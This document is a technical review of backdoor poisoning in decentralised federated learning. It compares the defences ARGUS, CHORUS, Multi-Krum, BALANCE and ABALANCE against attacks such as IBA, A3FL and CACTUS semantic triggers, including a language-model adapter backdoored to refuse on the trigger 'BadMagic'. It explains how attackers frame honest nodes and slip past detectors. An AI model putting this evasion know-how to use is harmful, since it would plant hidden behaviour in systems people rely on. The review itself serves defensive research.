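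If f is exactly zero, the steady state is aw/aw, which equals 1 for any a above zero, so honest nodes eventually reach the attacker's level whether they accept all its updates or one in a thousand. This is the same stubborn-agent result as for plain averaging. *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* (2024) also derives it for a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

Rejection can still delay the outcome. With w at 0.05 and no recovery, honest nodes reach half the attacker's level in about 14 rounds if they reject nothing, 55 rounds at 75% rejection and nearly 1,400 at 99%. Over a run of 160 rounds, 99% rejection would keep the mean intensity to about 8%. A finite training run can therefore end safely even if the backdoor never fades, but this delay does not protect a system that trains indefinitely.

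Gabrielli and Tolomei's spread model also has no recovery, and it sets no ceiling on the attackers' influence. Each round, attackers add a disturbance of fixed size, averaging spreads it, and nothing removes it. Influence grows for as long as training lasts, so Gabrielli and Tolomei total it over a fixed number of rounds. This suits their purpose, which is to compare attackers' positions in the network. The model can't give a rejection level that stays safe indefinitely, because the accumulated influence from any constant injection eventually exceeds any limit.

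### The rejection rate depends on the recovery rate

The formula can also be solved for the share of malicious updates that honest nodes can afford to accept if mean intensity is to stay at x:

a = f x / (w(1 − x))

With the values from the worked example, honest nodes must reject about 98% of malicious updates to keep x at 10%, accepting no more than 1.9%. If honest training removed 5% of the backdoor per round, rejecting 89% would be enough. The required rejection rate would be 78% if training removed 10% per round and 99.8% if it removed 0.1%.

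Doubling the attacker's weight w, by adding attackers or giving neighbours' models more weight, halves the share of malicious updates that honest nodes can accept. In the worked example, the required rejection rate would rise from about 98% to 99%.

The same calculation overestimated attack success by 19 to 25 percentage points where measurements exist, so these percentages are not forecasts. But even if the exact numbers are wrong, the outcome still depends on the ratio of injection to recovery. A defence that rejects 90% of malicious updates may work against a backdoor that fades quickly but fail against one that fades slowly, even in the same network.

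Published measures of persistence, such as the 50% cut-off that *BackFed* also uses, can give a rough value for the recovery rate, f. If attack success starts at 90% and takes 68 rounds to fall to 50%, f is about 0.86% per round. If it takes 7 rounds, f is about 8%. With w at 0.05, a defence must reject about 98% of malicious updates to keep the mean intensity at 10% for the slow-fading backdoor, and about 82% for the fast-fading one.

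## Detecting attackers imperfectly and then excluding them

The calculations so far assume that a fixed share of malicious updates gets through throughout training. Exclusion removes that assumption, because a node refuses everything an attacker sends after detecting it enough times. ARGUS, a defence built by Biswas and colleagues, works this way. With two attackers among sixteen nodes, honest nodes using ARGUS rejected 82.8% of malicious updates, and mean attack success was 2.9%. In the same researchers' periodic test, 75% of malicious updates were rejected and attack success was 34%, even though there was only one attacker. The gap is too large for eight extra points of rejection to explain, and much of it comes from the timing of the missed updates.

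### How ARGUS works

A node running ARGUS tests each neighbour's model before averaging it. For every output class, it searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the model assign images to that class. The search follows the model's gradients, which show what pixel changes would raise the class's score fastest, and on CIFAR-10 it refines its first guess in five steps. It uses at most one image per class from the node's own data. If the model contains a backdoor, the search tends to return something like the attacker's trigger.

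Clean models can also yield a pattern that looks like a trigger, especially when data are uneven. The node therefore requests the patterns that the sender's other neighbours recovered from that sender. The patterns should be much the same if the trigger is real, while false alarms differ from node to node.

To compare two patterns, ARGUS keeps only the strongest 5% of pixels in each (51 of 1,024 on CIFAR-10) and computes their structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images are. On CIFAR-10 a score above 0.42 counts as a match. Biswas and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random smooth patterns and set this cut-off at the score that 99% of the pairs fell below. The average pair scored about 0.2.

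By default, the node rejects the update if it has at least one matching neighbour. The attackers in these experiments know how the defence works. They deny finding anything in each other's models and send random patterns to frame honest nodes.

Each node also keeps a trust record for every neighbour. After two rejections in a row, the node treats the neighbour as a suspect and refuses its updates for up to three rounds, whatever the tests show. A third detection during those rounds leads to permanent exclusion. Otherwise, the neighbour regains its trusted status.

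Exclusion also saves computing time, since a node stops testing neighbours it has excluded. This matters because ARGUS multiplied the time per round by 3.7 on FEMNIST and by 9 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

### Results against other defences

The main comparison used two attackers among sixteen nodes. Each cell gives mean clean accuracy, then mean attack success, over three runs.

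| Defence | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.25 | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | FEMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | 48.4% / 0.1% | 54.7% / 0.1% | 73.5% / 0.0% | 48.2% / 0.0% |
| None | 35.3% / 78.0% | 43.2% / 72.4% | 69.4% / 99.8% | 28.3% / 46.9% |
| BadFL | 30.4% / 50.4% | 37.4% / 45.7% | 69.2% / 99.8% | 27.1% / 45.6% |
| Two-norm clipping | 31.0% / 29.3% | 38.4% / 24.9% | 68.0% / 57.7% | 20.0% / 9.4% |
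| Multi-Krum | 41.5% / 17.8% | 47.4% / 15.1% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 37.3% / 0.0% |
| ARGUS | 45.6% / 6.9% | 53.3% / 1.7% | 72.8% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 0.0% |

BadFL corrects a node's own parameters after local training and rejects no updates. Multi-Krum makes each node discard the neighbour's update that lies farthest from the others. Multi-Krum matched ARGUS on FEMNIST and did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, where attack success was 0.1% against 1.6% for ARGUS and both had a clean accuracy of 65.0%. ARGUS did better on CIFAR-10 when the data were unevenly distributed, which makes the distances that Multi-Krum relies on less informative.

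With Multi-Krum, each node discards one update per round even if none of its neighbours is an attacker. The fourteen honest nodes therefore discard fourteen updates each round. Each attacker has three neighbours, so at most six of these updates are malicious and at least eight are honest. Multi-Krum also keeps no record of past decisions, and an attacker whose update passes as ordinary in one round can try again in the next. Biswas and colleagues don't report its rejection rate, so it is unknown how much of the 15.1% attack success against it comes from such repeated misses.

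### When the misses happen

The 82.8% and 2.9% come from a single run with two attackers. The fairest comparison with the periodic test is a run with one attacker, in the same kind of network and on the same photographs. In that run, ARGUS rejected 83.8% of malicious updates and mean attack success was 0.7%. By linear interpolation between the periodic results at 75% and 100% rejection, attack success at 83.8% would be about 22%.

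Biswas and colleagues state that the rejection rates reported for ARGUS cover the whole run, including rounds in which a neighbour was already suspected or excluded. An attacker excluded in round 30 of 160 therefore adds 130 guaranteed rejections to the count, however poorly the detector performed before then.

At 83.8% rejection, each neighbour of the attacker accepted about 26 malicious updates in 160 rounds, compared with 40 in the periodic test at 75%. That is a third fewer, but attack success was almost fifty times lower.

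The same paper contains enough to estimate when exclusion happened, although it doesn't give the average round. For another purpose, the researchers counted pairs of successive rounds before exclusion, over three runs. They found 643 pairs on links from attackers to honest nodes and 17,112 on links between honest nodes. If the two attackers are not neighbours, each run has 6 links of the first kind and 36 of the second. The honest count fits well, since 36 links over three full runs would give 17,172 pairs. The attackers' links then lasted about 37 rounds on average:

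643 pairs ÷ 18 links ≈ 36 pairs, or 37 rounds

Honest nodes accepted 20% of malicious updates in these runs, so over 160 rounds the typical neighbour accepted about 32, refused about five and then excluded the attacker. While ARGUS was still testing the attacker, it caught only about one update in eight. Nearly all of the other rejections were automatic, after the attacker had been excluded.

This estimate averages over links, and a few slow exclusions could raise it. But it fits another observation in the paper, that recovered triggers match less well in early rounds because the backdoor is not yet fully formed. The updates ARGUS misses are therefore often those with the weakest backdoor.

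In the contagion calculation, timing affects the result even when the number of accepted malicious updates stays the same. The calculation uses the earlier values for one attacker (an average weight of 0.05 and a recovery rate of 0.86% per round). If honest nodes accept 26 rounds' worth of malicious updates spread evenly over 160 rounds, the mean intensity ends at about 45%. If they accept the same updates in the first 26 rounds and none afterwards, it rises to about 68% and then falls to 21% by the end, because honest training runs uninterrupted for the remaining 134 rounds.

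Even 21% is far above the measured 0.7%. The calculation wrongly treats the attacker's first updates as fully backdoored, and it also overestimated attack success in the periodic test. Under periodic rejection, honest nodes accepted every update from infected honest neighbours, but ARGUS can reject these updates too. In one run with ARGUS, an exposed node absorbed the backdoor, and its honest neighbours detected and rejected its updates.

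Late exclusion would help much less. Excluding the attacker at round 100 would have left the network much as it was in the silent-attacker test, where the backdoor still worked after the attacker had been silent for 80 rounds.

Across different runs, the rejection rate says little about the outcome:

| Run on CIFAR-10 | Attackers | Rejection rate | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic rejection | 1 of 16 | 75% | 34% |
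| ARGUS | 1 of 16 | 83.8% | 0.7% |
| ARGUS | 2 of 16 | 82.8% | 2.9% |
| ARGUS | 5 of 16 | 80.8% | 6.1% |
| ARGUS, moving trigger | 2 of 16 | 72.9% | 1.7% |
| ARGUS, cross in the centre | 2 of 16 | 99.3% | 13.1% |
| ARGUS, random network | 3 of 32 | 99.7% | 0.6% |

ARGUS rejected a slightly smaller share of malicious updates with the moving trigger than with the periodic schedule, but attack success was still only 1.7%. This is partly because the moving trigger is a weaker attack. Without any defence, moving the square to a new position each time reduced attack success from 79.0% to 49.7%.

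The cross is the strangest row, with 13.1% attack success even though, at 99.3% rejection, each neighbour accepted only about one malicious update in the whole run. A cross in the middle of a small photograph covers part of the object, so a clean model may sometimes choose the target class by mistake, but this is a guess. Attack success for this trigger under the idealised defence would show how many of the errors have nothing to do with a backdoor, but Biswas and colleagues don't report it.

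### The probability of exclusion

Biswas and colleagues also derive bounds on two errors: failing to exclude an attacker, and excluding an honest neighbour. Suppose a node rejects a given neighbour's update with probability r in every round, independently of other rounds. Starting from any round, the probability of two rejections in a row followed by at least one more in the next three rounds is:

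π(r) = r² × [1 − (1 − r)³]

ARGUS accepted 20.0% of malicious updates and 98.9% of honest ones on CIFAR-10. The rejection rate r is therefore 0.8 for an attacker, which makes π 0.64 × 0.992, or about 0.635. For an honest neighbour, r is 0.011 and π is about 0.0000039.

To bound an attacker's chance of surviving 50 rounds, the proof divides them into eight blocks of six, ignoring the last two rounds. A block certainly ends in exclusion if it starts with an accepted update and continues with the sequence above. This has probability 0.2 × 0.635, or 0.127. The probability that all eight blocks fail to produce the pattern is:

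(1 − 0.127)⁸ ≈ 33.7%

The initial acceptance simplifies the proof by guaranteeing that the count of successive rejections starts from zero, but it also makes the bound very loose. There is a 51% chance that an attacker's first three updates are all rejected, which excludes the attacker at once, and the proof leaves out this case. A tighter calculation that follows every possible state of the trust record gives a chance of survival below 0.01%.

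For an honest neighbour, the fatal sequence could begin in any of 48 rounds. Adding up the probabilities gives 48 × 0.0000039, or about 0.02%.

Independence between rounds matters more for honest nodes than for attackers. A detector that wrongly rejects an honest update is somewhat more likely to do so again in the next round, and exclusion depends on runs of rejections. At the measured correlation of 0.09, the bound for an honest neighbour rises from 0.02% to 0.62%. At a correlation of 0.6, it would be 19.4%. The tighter bound for attackers stays below 0.01% in both cases.

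The formula also needs a constant rejection rate, but the 80% already includes automatic refusals after exclusion, so using it to predict exclusion would count the same effect twice. If a node had an 80% chance of catching the attacker in every round, exclusion would take about four rounds on average, but the counts above suggest about 37.

With a detection rate of 13%, closer to what those counts imply, the first formula gives an upper limit of 96% on the chance that an attacker survives 50 rounds. ARGUS did better than this limit because detection improved as the backdoor formed. But the 0.01% figure applies to an idealised detector, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that ARGUS would miss an attacker in practice.

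### What a stricter detector costs

The similarity cut-off controls how readily neighbours confirm a suspicion. Biswas and colleagues varied this cut-off in a network with two attackers. The last column below is inferred from the total rejection rate.

| Similarity cut-off | Total rejection rate | Clean accuracy | Mean attack success | Highest possible rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (local detection alone) | 75.7% | 45.3% | 1.1% | 100% |
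| 0.27 | 37.7% | 44.1% | 1.5% | 100% |
| 0.42 (recommended) | 13.3% | 54.2% | 2.9% | 93% |
| 0.57 | 11.4% | 55.3% | 5.7% | 80% |
| 0.72 | 8.4% | 50.9% | 47.7% | 59% |
| 1 (no defence) | 0.0% | 45.0% | 79.0% | 0% |

The fourteen honest nodes receive 42 updates per round. If the attackers are not neighbours, 6 of these are malicious, or 14.3%. The number of honest links already pointed to this arrangement, and the researchers describe a total rejection rate of 14% as on a par with the idealised defence, which rejects only malicious updates. Even if a node made no mistakes at all, a total rejection rate of 8.4% could therefore include at most 59% of the malicious updates:

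8.4 ÷ 14.3 ≈ 59%

The real rejection rate is lower if any of the rejected updates were honest. At the recommended setting, it is at most 93%, and the reported rate is 82.8%.

Attack success fell by 42 points between the cut-offs of 0.72 and 0.57, although nodes rejected only three more updates in every hundred. Exclusion could produce such a drop. If a slightly more sensitive detector detects the attacker three times close together, the attacker is excluded and all its later updates are rejected without further detection. A detector that detects the attacker just as often but at long intervals never excludes it.

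Clean accuracy is highest when the cut-off is in the middle of its range. A lax cut-off lets the attack lower accuracy, while a strict one makes nodes reject honest updates and lose what their neighbours have learned. Lowering the cut-off from 0.42 to 0.27 reduced attack success by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by 10 points. The settings near the middle differ by about a point in accuracy, which could easily be noise.

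The convergence analysis in the same paper shows how isolated a node becomes. With three honest neighbours and a probability p of rejecting each one, the average weight a node gives to its own model is:

(1 − p⁴) / (4(1 − p))

A node that rejects nothing gives its own update a weight of 25%. Local detection alone rejected at least 72% of honest updates, which raises that weight to about 65%. The node then learns mostly from its own data, which contain few examples of some classes.

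The problem grows as data become more uneven. Without confirmation from neighbours, nodes rejected 43.5% of all updates on even data and 82% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.25. At 0.25, clean accuracy was about 35%, 13 points below the idealised defence. The undefended network had the same accuracy, so local detection stopped the backdoor but recovered none of the accuracy lost to the attack. Asking neighbours for confirmation lowered the total rejection rate to 14% and raised clean accuracy to 45.6%.

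FEMNIST is an exception, because clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the idealised defence even though ARGUS rejected between 27% and 40% of honest updates, depending on the trigger. These rates include refusals after exclusion, so some honest nodes had probably permanently excluded each other. Losing honest updates seems to harm accuracy much less on this handwriting task than on CIFAR-10.

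### Giving excluded nodes a way back

Permanent exclusion is a harsh penalty in a sparse network. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that an honest node with three neighbours loses a third of its connections if one of them wrongly excludes it. Their defence, CHORUS, therefore retests excluded neighbours every ten rounds. A neighbour that passes is first treated as a suspect and must regain full trust.

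CHORUS protects language models, so it cannot search over pixels. Nodes exchange adapters, small sets of extra parameters that they train while leaving the main model unchanged. The attacker trains its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". To test a received adapter, an honest node gives it an example of a refusal and counts how often it copies the example. The node also tries to recover the exact refusal that an attacker may have trained the adapter to memorise. Neighbours pool their evidence, as in ARGUS.

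In tests with one attacker among sixteen nodes, CHORUS rejected every malicious adapter and at most 4.7% of honest ones. Attack success on the attacker's three neighbours was at most 2.2%, compared with 48% to 63% without a defence. In the runs with reported timing, CHORUS excluded the attacker in round 5. That was early enough because, without a defence, attack success stayed near its normal level for about ten rounds before climbing.

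Re-checking excluded nodes can also help an attacker. One attacker trained its adapter to pass the first test. By the re-check in round 15, its three neighbours measured refusal rates of 6.7%, 16.7% and 0%, all below the 25% cut-off. The first test alone would have let it back in, but the second test caught it. No honest node was excluded in any run, so the experiments don't show the benefit of re-checking, which is to readmit honest nodes excluded by mistake.

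Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also ran the first test by itself, with no exclusion. It rejected 90.3% of malicious adapters, and attack success on the attacker's neighbours was 1.85%, the same as under the full system. This is better than the contagion calculation would suggest when some malicious adapters keep getting through. But the runs lasted only 24 rounds, and even an undefended network shows no effect for about the first half of them. The rejection rate also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.8 percentage points.

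AlignIns, an existing detector that compares the direction and signs of updates, rejected 75% of malicious adapters on average over three runs. Attack success on the worst-affected honest node was 3.3% and 5.0% in two of the runs, and 100% in the third.

### When neighbours can't confirm

ARGUS relies on honest nodes to confirm that a suspected node is an attacker. It did worst in a fully connected network of eight nodes, four of them attackers, where Biswas and colleagues raised the number of required confirmations from one to three. A lower number would have made it easier for the attackers to work together to frame honest nodes. But an honest node that suspected an attacker had only three other honest nodes to ask, so all of them had to recover a matching trigger in the same round. If each of the four honest nodes recovered the trigger 64% of the time, independently of the others, all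 four would succeed in the same round only 17% of the time.

The measured rejection rate was 16.4%, and mean attack success was 26.0% after 250 rounds. No honest update was rejected. The researchers expect that training for longer after the attackers are excluded would lower attack success further. They don't report a run of this network without a defence, so it's unclear how much protection ARGUS gave.

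Even in a network with few attackers, a badly placed node may have no witness. This was true of the two exposed nodes on the ring, at 48.5% attack success, and of the node at 15.8% in the better connected network. That node did better partly because it averaged the malicious model with two honest neighbours' models instead of one. Requiring more confirmations protects honest nodes from false accusations but leaves more nodes exposed in this way. The right number depends on how many neighbours each node has and how many of them might be attackers.

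### Triggers that are not patches

ARGUS looks for a small pattern that an attacker adds to an image. A semantic trigger is a natural feature of the input, such as a pair of sunglasses, whose position and appearance vary between examples. Biswas and colleagues exclude semantic triggers from their defence and say that whether they are even applicable in decentralised learning is an open problem.

*CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) showed that semantic triggers can spread between nodes. The attacker makes pairs of examples from the target class, one with the trigger and one without, and keeps the correct label on both. In a speech task, it mixes a cough into recordings of the word "stop". It measures how the cough shifts the model's internal representation of the recording, adds that shift to the representations of other words, and trains the model to answer "stop" for the shifted representations.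 The attacker therefore doesn't need mislabelled recordings of other words with a cough in them.

The tests of the attack ran for 20 rounds in fully connected networks of ten nodes, three of them attackers, with data distributed evenly across the nodes. Attack success is the mean over the honest nodes.

| Task | Trigger | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Mean over nine aggregation rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
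| Spoken commands | A cough | 95.4% | 0.4% | 51.2% |
| News post titles | Added words about a source or evidence | 78.2% | 28.2% | 71.1% |
| Malware detection | Five shifted measurements | 46.0% | 4.5% | 25.7% |
| Hair colour in photographs | Sunglasses | 32.4% | 2.9% | 20.3% |

Multi-Krum worked well on three of the tasks, under conditions that favour it. Krum, a simpler method that keeps only one update, also worked well on those three, but attack success on the titles was still 78.6%. Taking the median of each parameter raised attack success on the photographs from 32.4% to 45.8%. A defence that works on one kind of data may therefore have no effect on another.

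The attack's success also depends on the number of attackers, the network and how evenly the data is spread. On spoken commands, averaged over the nine rules, attack success was 1.1% with one attacker among the ten nodes. With three attackers, it was 15.2% on a ring and 11.3% in the fully connected network with very uneven data. It dropped to 6.0% in a network of fifty nodes with the same share of attackers. The network in which ARGUS was tested is sparse, has uneven data and usually contains few attackers, so this attack might not do well there even without a defence.

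*CACTUS* doesn't include ARGUS among its nine rules, so nobody has measured how ARGUS would respond. A search for a fixed patch might still find a pattern that happens to activate the backdoor, but ARGUS would confirm it only if neighbours found similar ones. If they didn't, ARGUS would reject few malicious updates and exclusion would never begin.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) reports high attack success with semantic triggers under several aggregation rules in server-based federated learning, and warns that testing only with artificial patches can make defences look better than they are. Its attack, SABLE, did much worse when Feng and Stiller tried it in decentralised learning, with mean success of 0.4% on spoken commands and 4.9% on photographs, though it still reached 66.0% on the titles.

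## Thirteen defences when 15% of nodes are attackers

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own defences. BackDFL, a benchmark by Bouchiha and colleagues, tests thirteen defences against the same attacks, although one of them is their own. It does not include ARGUS.

The default network has twenty nodes, three of them attackers, and each node has ten neighbours. The attackers poison 25% of their training data, and in the main comparison they attack only from round 30 to round 60. The benchmark scores a defence by the attack success rate on the worst-affected honest node and counts 50% or more as a failure.

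If the attackers' positions are random, about one honest node in eight has all three attackers as neighbours. Under plain averaging, the attackers supply 15% of that node's next model. The benchmark's score probably comes from one of these exposed nodes, so it isn't comparable with the mean rates for ARGUS.

### How BALANCE and Multi-Krum choose what to reject

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, proposed BALANCE, in which a node compares each neighbour's model with its own. Node i accepts the model of node j if:

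‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ γ e^(−κt/T) ‖wᵢ‖

The left side is the distance between the two models, ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the node's own model, t is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. Fang and colleagues set γ to 0.3 and κ to 1, so the threshold starts at 30% of the model's length and shrinks to 11% by the last round. It shrinks because honest models should move closer together as training goes on. Nodes accept malicious models if γ is too large, and they reject honest ones if κ is so large that the threshold shrinks too fast.

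In Fang and colleagues' own tests of BALANCE, with 20% of nodes as attackers, attack success on the worst node was 1% or 2% on all four real datasets. But the attack was crude. Without a defence, it raised the error rate on clean images of handwritten digits to 90%, the same as assigning every digit to one class. An attack that destructive probably moves a model a long way, which makes it easy to detect by measuring distance between models. In BackDFL, where the attacks do less damage to clean accuracy, BALANCE failed in seven of twelve settings.

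Multi-Krum compares the received models with one another and averages those with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's score as its average squared distance to the n − f closest models, counting itself, where n is the number of models and f is the number that may be malicious. Multi-Krum extends Krum, which was designed for a central server that receives every update (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*).

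Suppose a node receives five one-parameter models with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and f is 1. Each score then uses four models:

| Model | Four closest models | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 2, 3, 4, 9 | 27.5 |

If the node drops one model, it drops the 9, whether that came from an attacker or from an honest node with unusual data while the attacker sent the 4.

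The score leaves out the most distant models because attackers could otherwise cooperate. Blanchard and colleagues point out that some attackers could send extreme values to drag the overall centre away from the honest models, and another could then place its own model at that centre and be selected.

Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They bound the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest models. When Multi-Krum keeps seven of ten models and up to three may be malicious, their formulas give a worst-case ratio between 3 and about 7.8. Taking square roots shows that the largest shift attackers can cause is between 1.7 and 2.8 times the honest models' typical distance from their average. No aggregation rule can guarantee a shift below about 0.87 times that distance in this case.

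The permitted shift grows with the spread of the honest models, so uneven data weaken the guarantee. The bound also limits only how far the output moves, and a small movement in the right direction may be enough for a backdoor.

### How a contaminated node starts accepting the attacker

BALANCE measures distance from the node's own model, so if that model absorbs part of the backdoor, the range BALANCE accepts moves towards the attacker's updates.

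In this invented example, one number describes how much of the backdoor a model contains. A clean node at 0 has three neighbours: a clean one at 0, an infected honest one at 2.4 and an attacker at 3.5. The neighbours' values stay fixed, and for now the node does no local training. Its model has a length of about 10, and training lasts 100 rounds, so the threshold starts near 3. The node gives half the weight to its own model and half to the average of the models it accepts.

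| Round | Node's own value | Threshold | Clean neighbour (0) | Infected neighbour (2.4) | Attacker (3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.97 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.94 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 43 | 1.97 | 1.95 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 100 | 2.95 | 1.10 | rejects | accepts | accepts |

In the first round, the attacker's model is 3.5 away from the node's, so the node rejects it. Averaging in the infected neighbour raises the node to 0.6, which puts the attacker 2.9 away, and the node accepts its model. By round 43, the node has moved so far that the shrinking threshold excludes its clean neighbour. The node's rejection rate for the attacker fell from 100% to zero, although the attacker sent the same model throughout.

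Local training on clean data can prevent this. If training halved the node's value every round, the value would never exceed 0.4 and the attacker would stay outside the threshold.

Infected neighbours can also cause Multi-Krum to reject a clean model, even though it doesn't use the node's own model as the standard. In the version that Biswas and colleagues ran, with three neighbours per node and one rejection per round, each model's score depends only on its distance to the closest other model. With the neighbours above, the attacker's and infected node's models are 1.1 apart, while the clean node's model is 2.4 from the closest other model, so Multi-Krum would drop the clean model in the first round.

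Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that contamination of the reference model explains their results, but they don't report which updates nodes accepted before and after infection.

### A threshold that adapts to the neighbours

BALANCE sets its threshold without regard to how far apart the neighbours' models are. Bouchiha and colleagues therefore built an adaptive version, ABALANCE, which calculates the threshold from the distances that the node observes:

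τ(t) = min(median(d) + σ, τ(t−1)) / (1 + γσλ(t))

d stands for the distances between the node's own model and its neighbours' models, and σ is their median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical distance lies from the median. λ(t) grows during training, which tightens the rule.

If ten neighbours are at distances 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10, the median is 4 and σ is 1. At the start, the threshold is 5 and the node rejects the models at distances 9 and 10. Later, with γ at 0.3 and λ at 0.5, the same distances give a threshold of about 4.3, so the node also rejects the two models at distance 5.

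The minimum in the formula prevents the threshold from rising, so an attacker can't loosen it late in training by making the distances more varied. But the node still measures distance from its own model, and contamination of that model can bring an attacker within the threshold.

### The same defences with and without a server

Bouchiha and colleagues tested the effect of decentralisation by running the same attack on server-based and decentralised versions of HAR, a task in which a small model recognises six physical activities from smartphone sensor readings. They used Neurotoxin, the weakest of the three attacks in the main comparison.

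With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and SPP (another defence designed for servers) kept attack success on the shared model between 16% and 21%, and the backdoor disappeared as soon as the attack ended. Without a server, attack success against SPP was close to 100% on the worst-affected node. Multi-Krum and FLAME still gave some protection, but the backdoor lasted longer, especially in larger networks. DeepSight and Weak-DP were already weak with a server, and attack success against them also reached almost 100% without one.

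Part of the difference comes from the metric, because the worst of seventeen models usually looks worse than a single shared one. That could explain a modest gap but hardly a rise from about 20% to almost 100%. A server also compares all the updates at once, whereas a node sees only ten and so has less evidence of what is unusual.

A score of 16% on this task may mean that there is no working backdoor. If the triggered test set includes examples that already belong to the target class, a clean model will score about one in six. The lowest scores on other datasets fit this explanation, at about 13% on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and about 4% on GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes).

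### Three attacks, two collections of images

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each with even and uneven data distributions. The IBA and A3FL attacks optimise the trigger to get past defences, while Neurotoxin uses a fixed method. IBA was the most effective. Bouchiha and colleagues report that defences failed in 75% of settings against IBA, 35% against A3FL and 21% against Neurotoxin, although their results table shows 40 failures in 52 settings for IBA, which is 77%.

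The table below gives attack success on the worst honest node for four of the defences.

| Attack and data | BALANCE | ABALANCE | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, CIFAR-10, even | 51.2% | 19.6% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Neurotoxin, CIFAR-10, uneven | 55.3% | 48.5% | 20.5% | 23.9% |
| Neurotoxin, GTSRB, even | 7.9% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 10.6% |
| Neurotoxin, GTSRB, uneven | 51.1% | 9.5% | 77.3% | 6.4% |
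| A3FL, CIFAR-10, even | 49.0% | 46.4% | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| A3FL, CIFAR-10, uneven | 50.4% | 48.6% | 77.6% | 43.6% |
| A3FL, GTSRB, even | 45.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| A3FL, GTSRB, uneven | 45.7% | 7.4% | 85.1% | 36.4% |
| IBA, CIFAR-10, even | 72.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% | 87.4% |
| IBA, CIFAR-10, uneven | 85.7% | 91.2% | 79.3% | 88.2% |
| IBA, GTSRB, even | 46.5% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| IBA, GTSRB, uneven | 57.1% | 37.0% | 84.1% | 67.9% |

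On CIFAR-10, IBA defeated all thirteen defences. DeepSight did best, holding the attack's success rate to 68% on even data. Since the defences failed even when the data were even, uneven data can't be the main reason they failed. Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's classes are harder to separate, which leaves more room for an optimised trigger. On GTSRB, six defences held IBA to 10% or less with even data. With uneven data, only ABALANCE, SPP and UBAR kept it below 50%, at 37% to 40%.

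Multi-Krum was the most sensitive to uneven data. Against IBA on GTSRB, attack success rose from 4.6% with even data to 84.1% with uneven data, with the same number of attackers. Biswas and colleagues measured a much smaller rise in mean attack success on CIFAR-10.

The adaptive threshold cut average attack success over the twelve settings from 52% with BALANCE to 35% with ABALANCE. FLAME did about as well, at 34%. But ABALANCE did worse than BALANCE in both tests of IBA on CIFAR-10, where attack success against ABALANCE was about 90%. Adapting the threshold to the distances doesn't help if a malicious model is no farther away than the honest ones.

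### Some defences did worse than plain averaging

The main comparison has no undefended runs, so it doesn't show how much each defence helped. A separate test of batch size (the number of images in each training step) includes plain averaging as a baseline, with 58.4% attack success at the default size. At that size, FLAME and ABALANCE had the same attack success as in the A3FL test on uneven GTSRB, so the settings were almost certainly the same. Six of the thirteen defences had higher attack success than plain averaging, including Multi-Krum at 85.1%.

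Rejecting honest models can have this effect. If a node with three attackers among its ten neighbours accepts everything, the attackers supply 15% of its next model. If it drops three honest models and keeps all three malicious ones, their share rises to about 21%. The three attackers train for the same goal, so their models may lie close together, which would improve their Multi-Krum scores. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the benchmark doesn't record which models nodes dropped.

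The batch-size test also makes ABALANCE look less reliable. The figures are for the worst honest node on GTSRB.

| Images per batch | Plain averaging | FLAME | ABALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61.2% | 51.3% | 57.6% |
| 32 (default) | 58.4% | 36.4% | 7.4% |
| 48 | 53.6% | 32.3% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 51.0% | 10.4% | 10.3% |

ABALANCE worked best with the default setting. With batches of 16, it was only 4 points better than no defence. Bouchiha and colleagues mention repeated runs only for their tests of network shape, so some of these swings may be noise, which would make the main comparison equally uncertain. Attack success against FLAME on GTSRB rose with more local training, from 10.2% with one pass through the local data per round to 47.8% with ten.

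As the share of attackers grew, the best defences failed sooner on some tasks than on others. Against a short attack, Multi-Krum, FLAME and ABALANCE still worked on the easier tasks when 25% of nodes were attackers. On HAR, they held final attack success to 20% even with 40% attackers. On GTSRB, their protection weakened sharply once more than a third of nodes were attackers.

On CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with 100 classes, IBA's peak was lower than on CIFAR-10 under most defences, but the backdoor lasted more than 40 rounds against nearly all of them.

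### The shape of the network

Bouchiha and colleagues tested six networks on HAR with Neurotoxin, a setting they describe as favourable to defences. Without a defence, peak attack success ranged from 65.3% in a network of fifty nodes with ten neighbours each to 97.8% on a ring. In three random networks with shortcuts between distant nodes, it peaked at about 88% to 95%.

The averaging rule helps explain the ring's high peak. On a ring, a node has only two neighbours, so one attacking neighbour supplies a quarter of the node's next model instead of a twentieth. The low peak of 65.3% is harder to interpret, because that network was both larger than the others and regular in shape.

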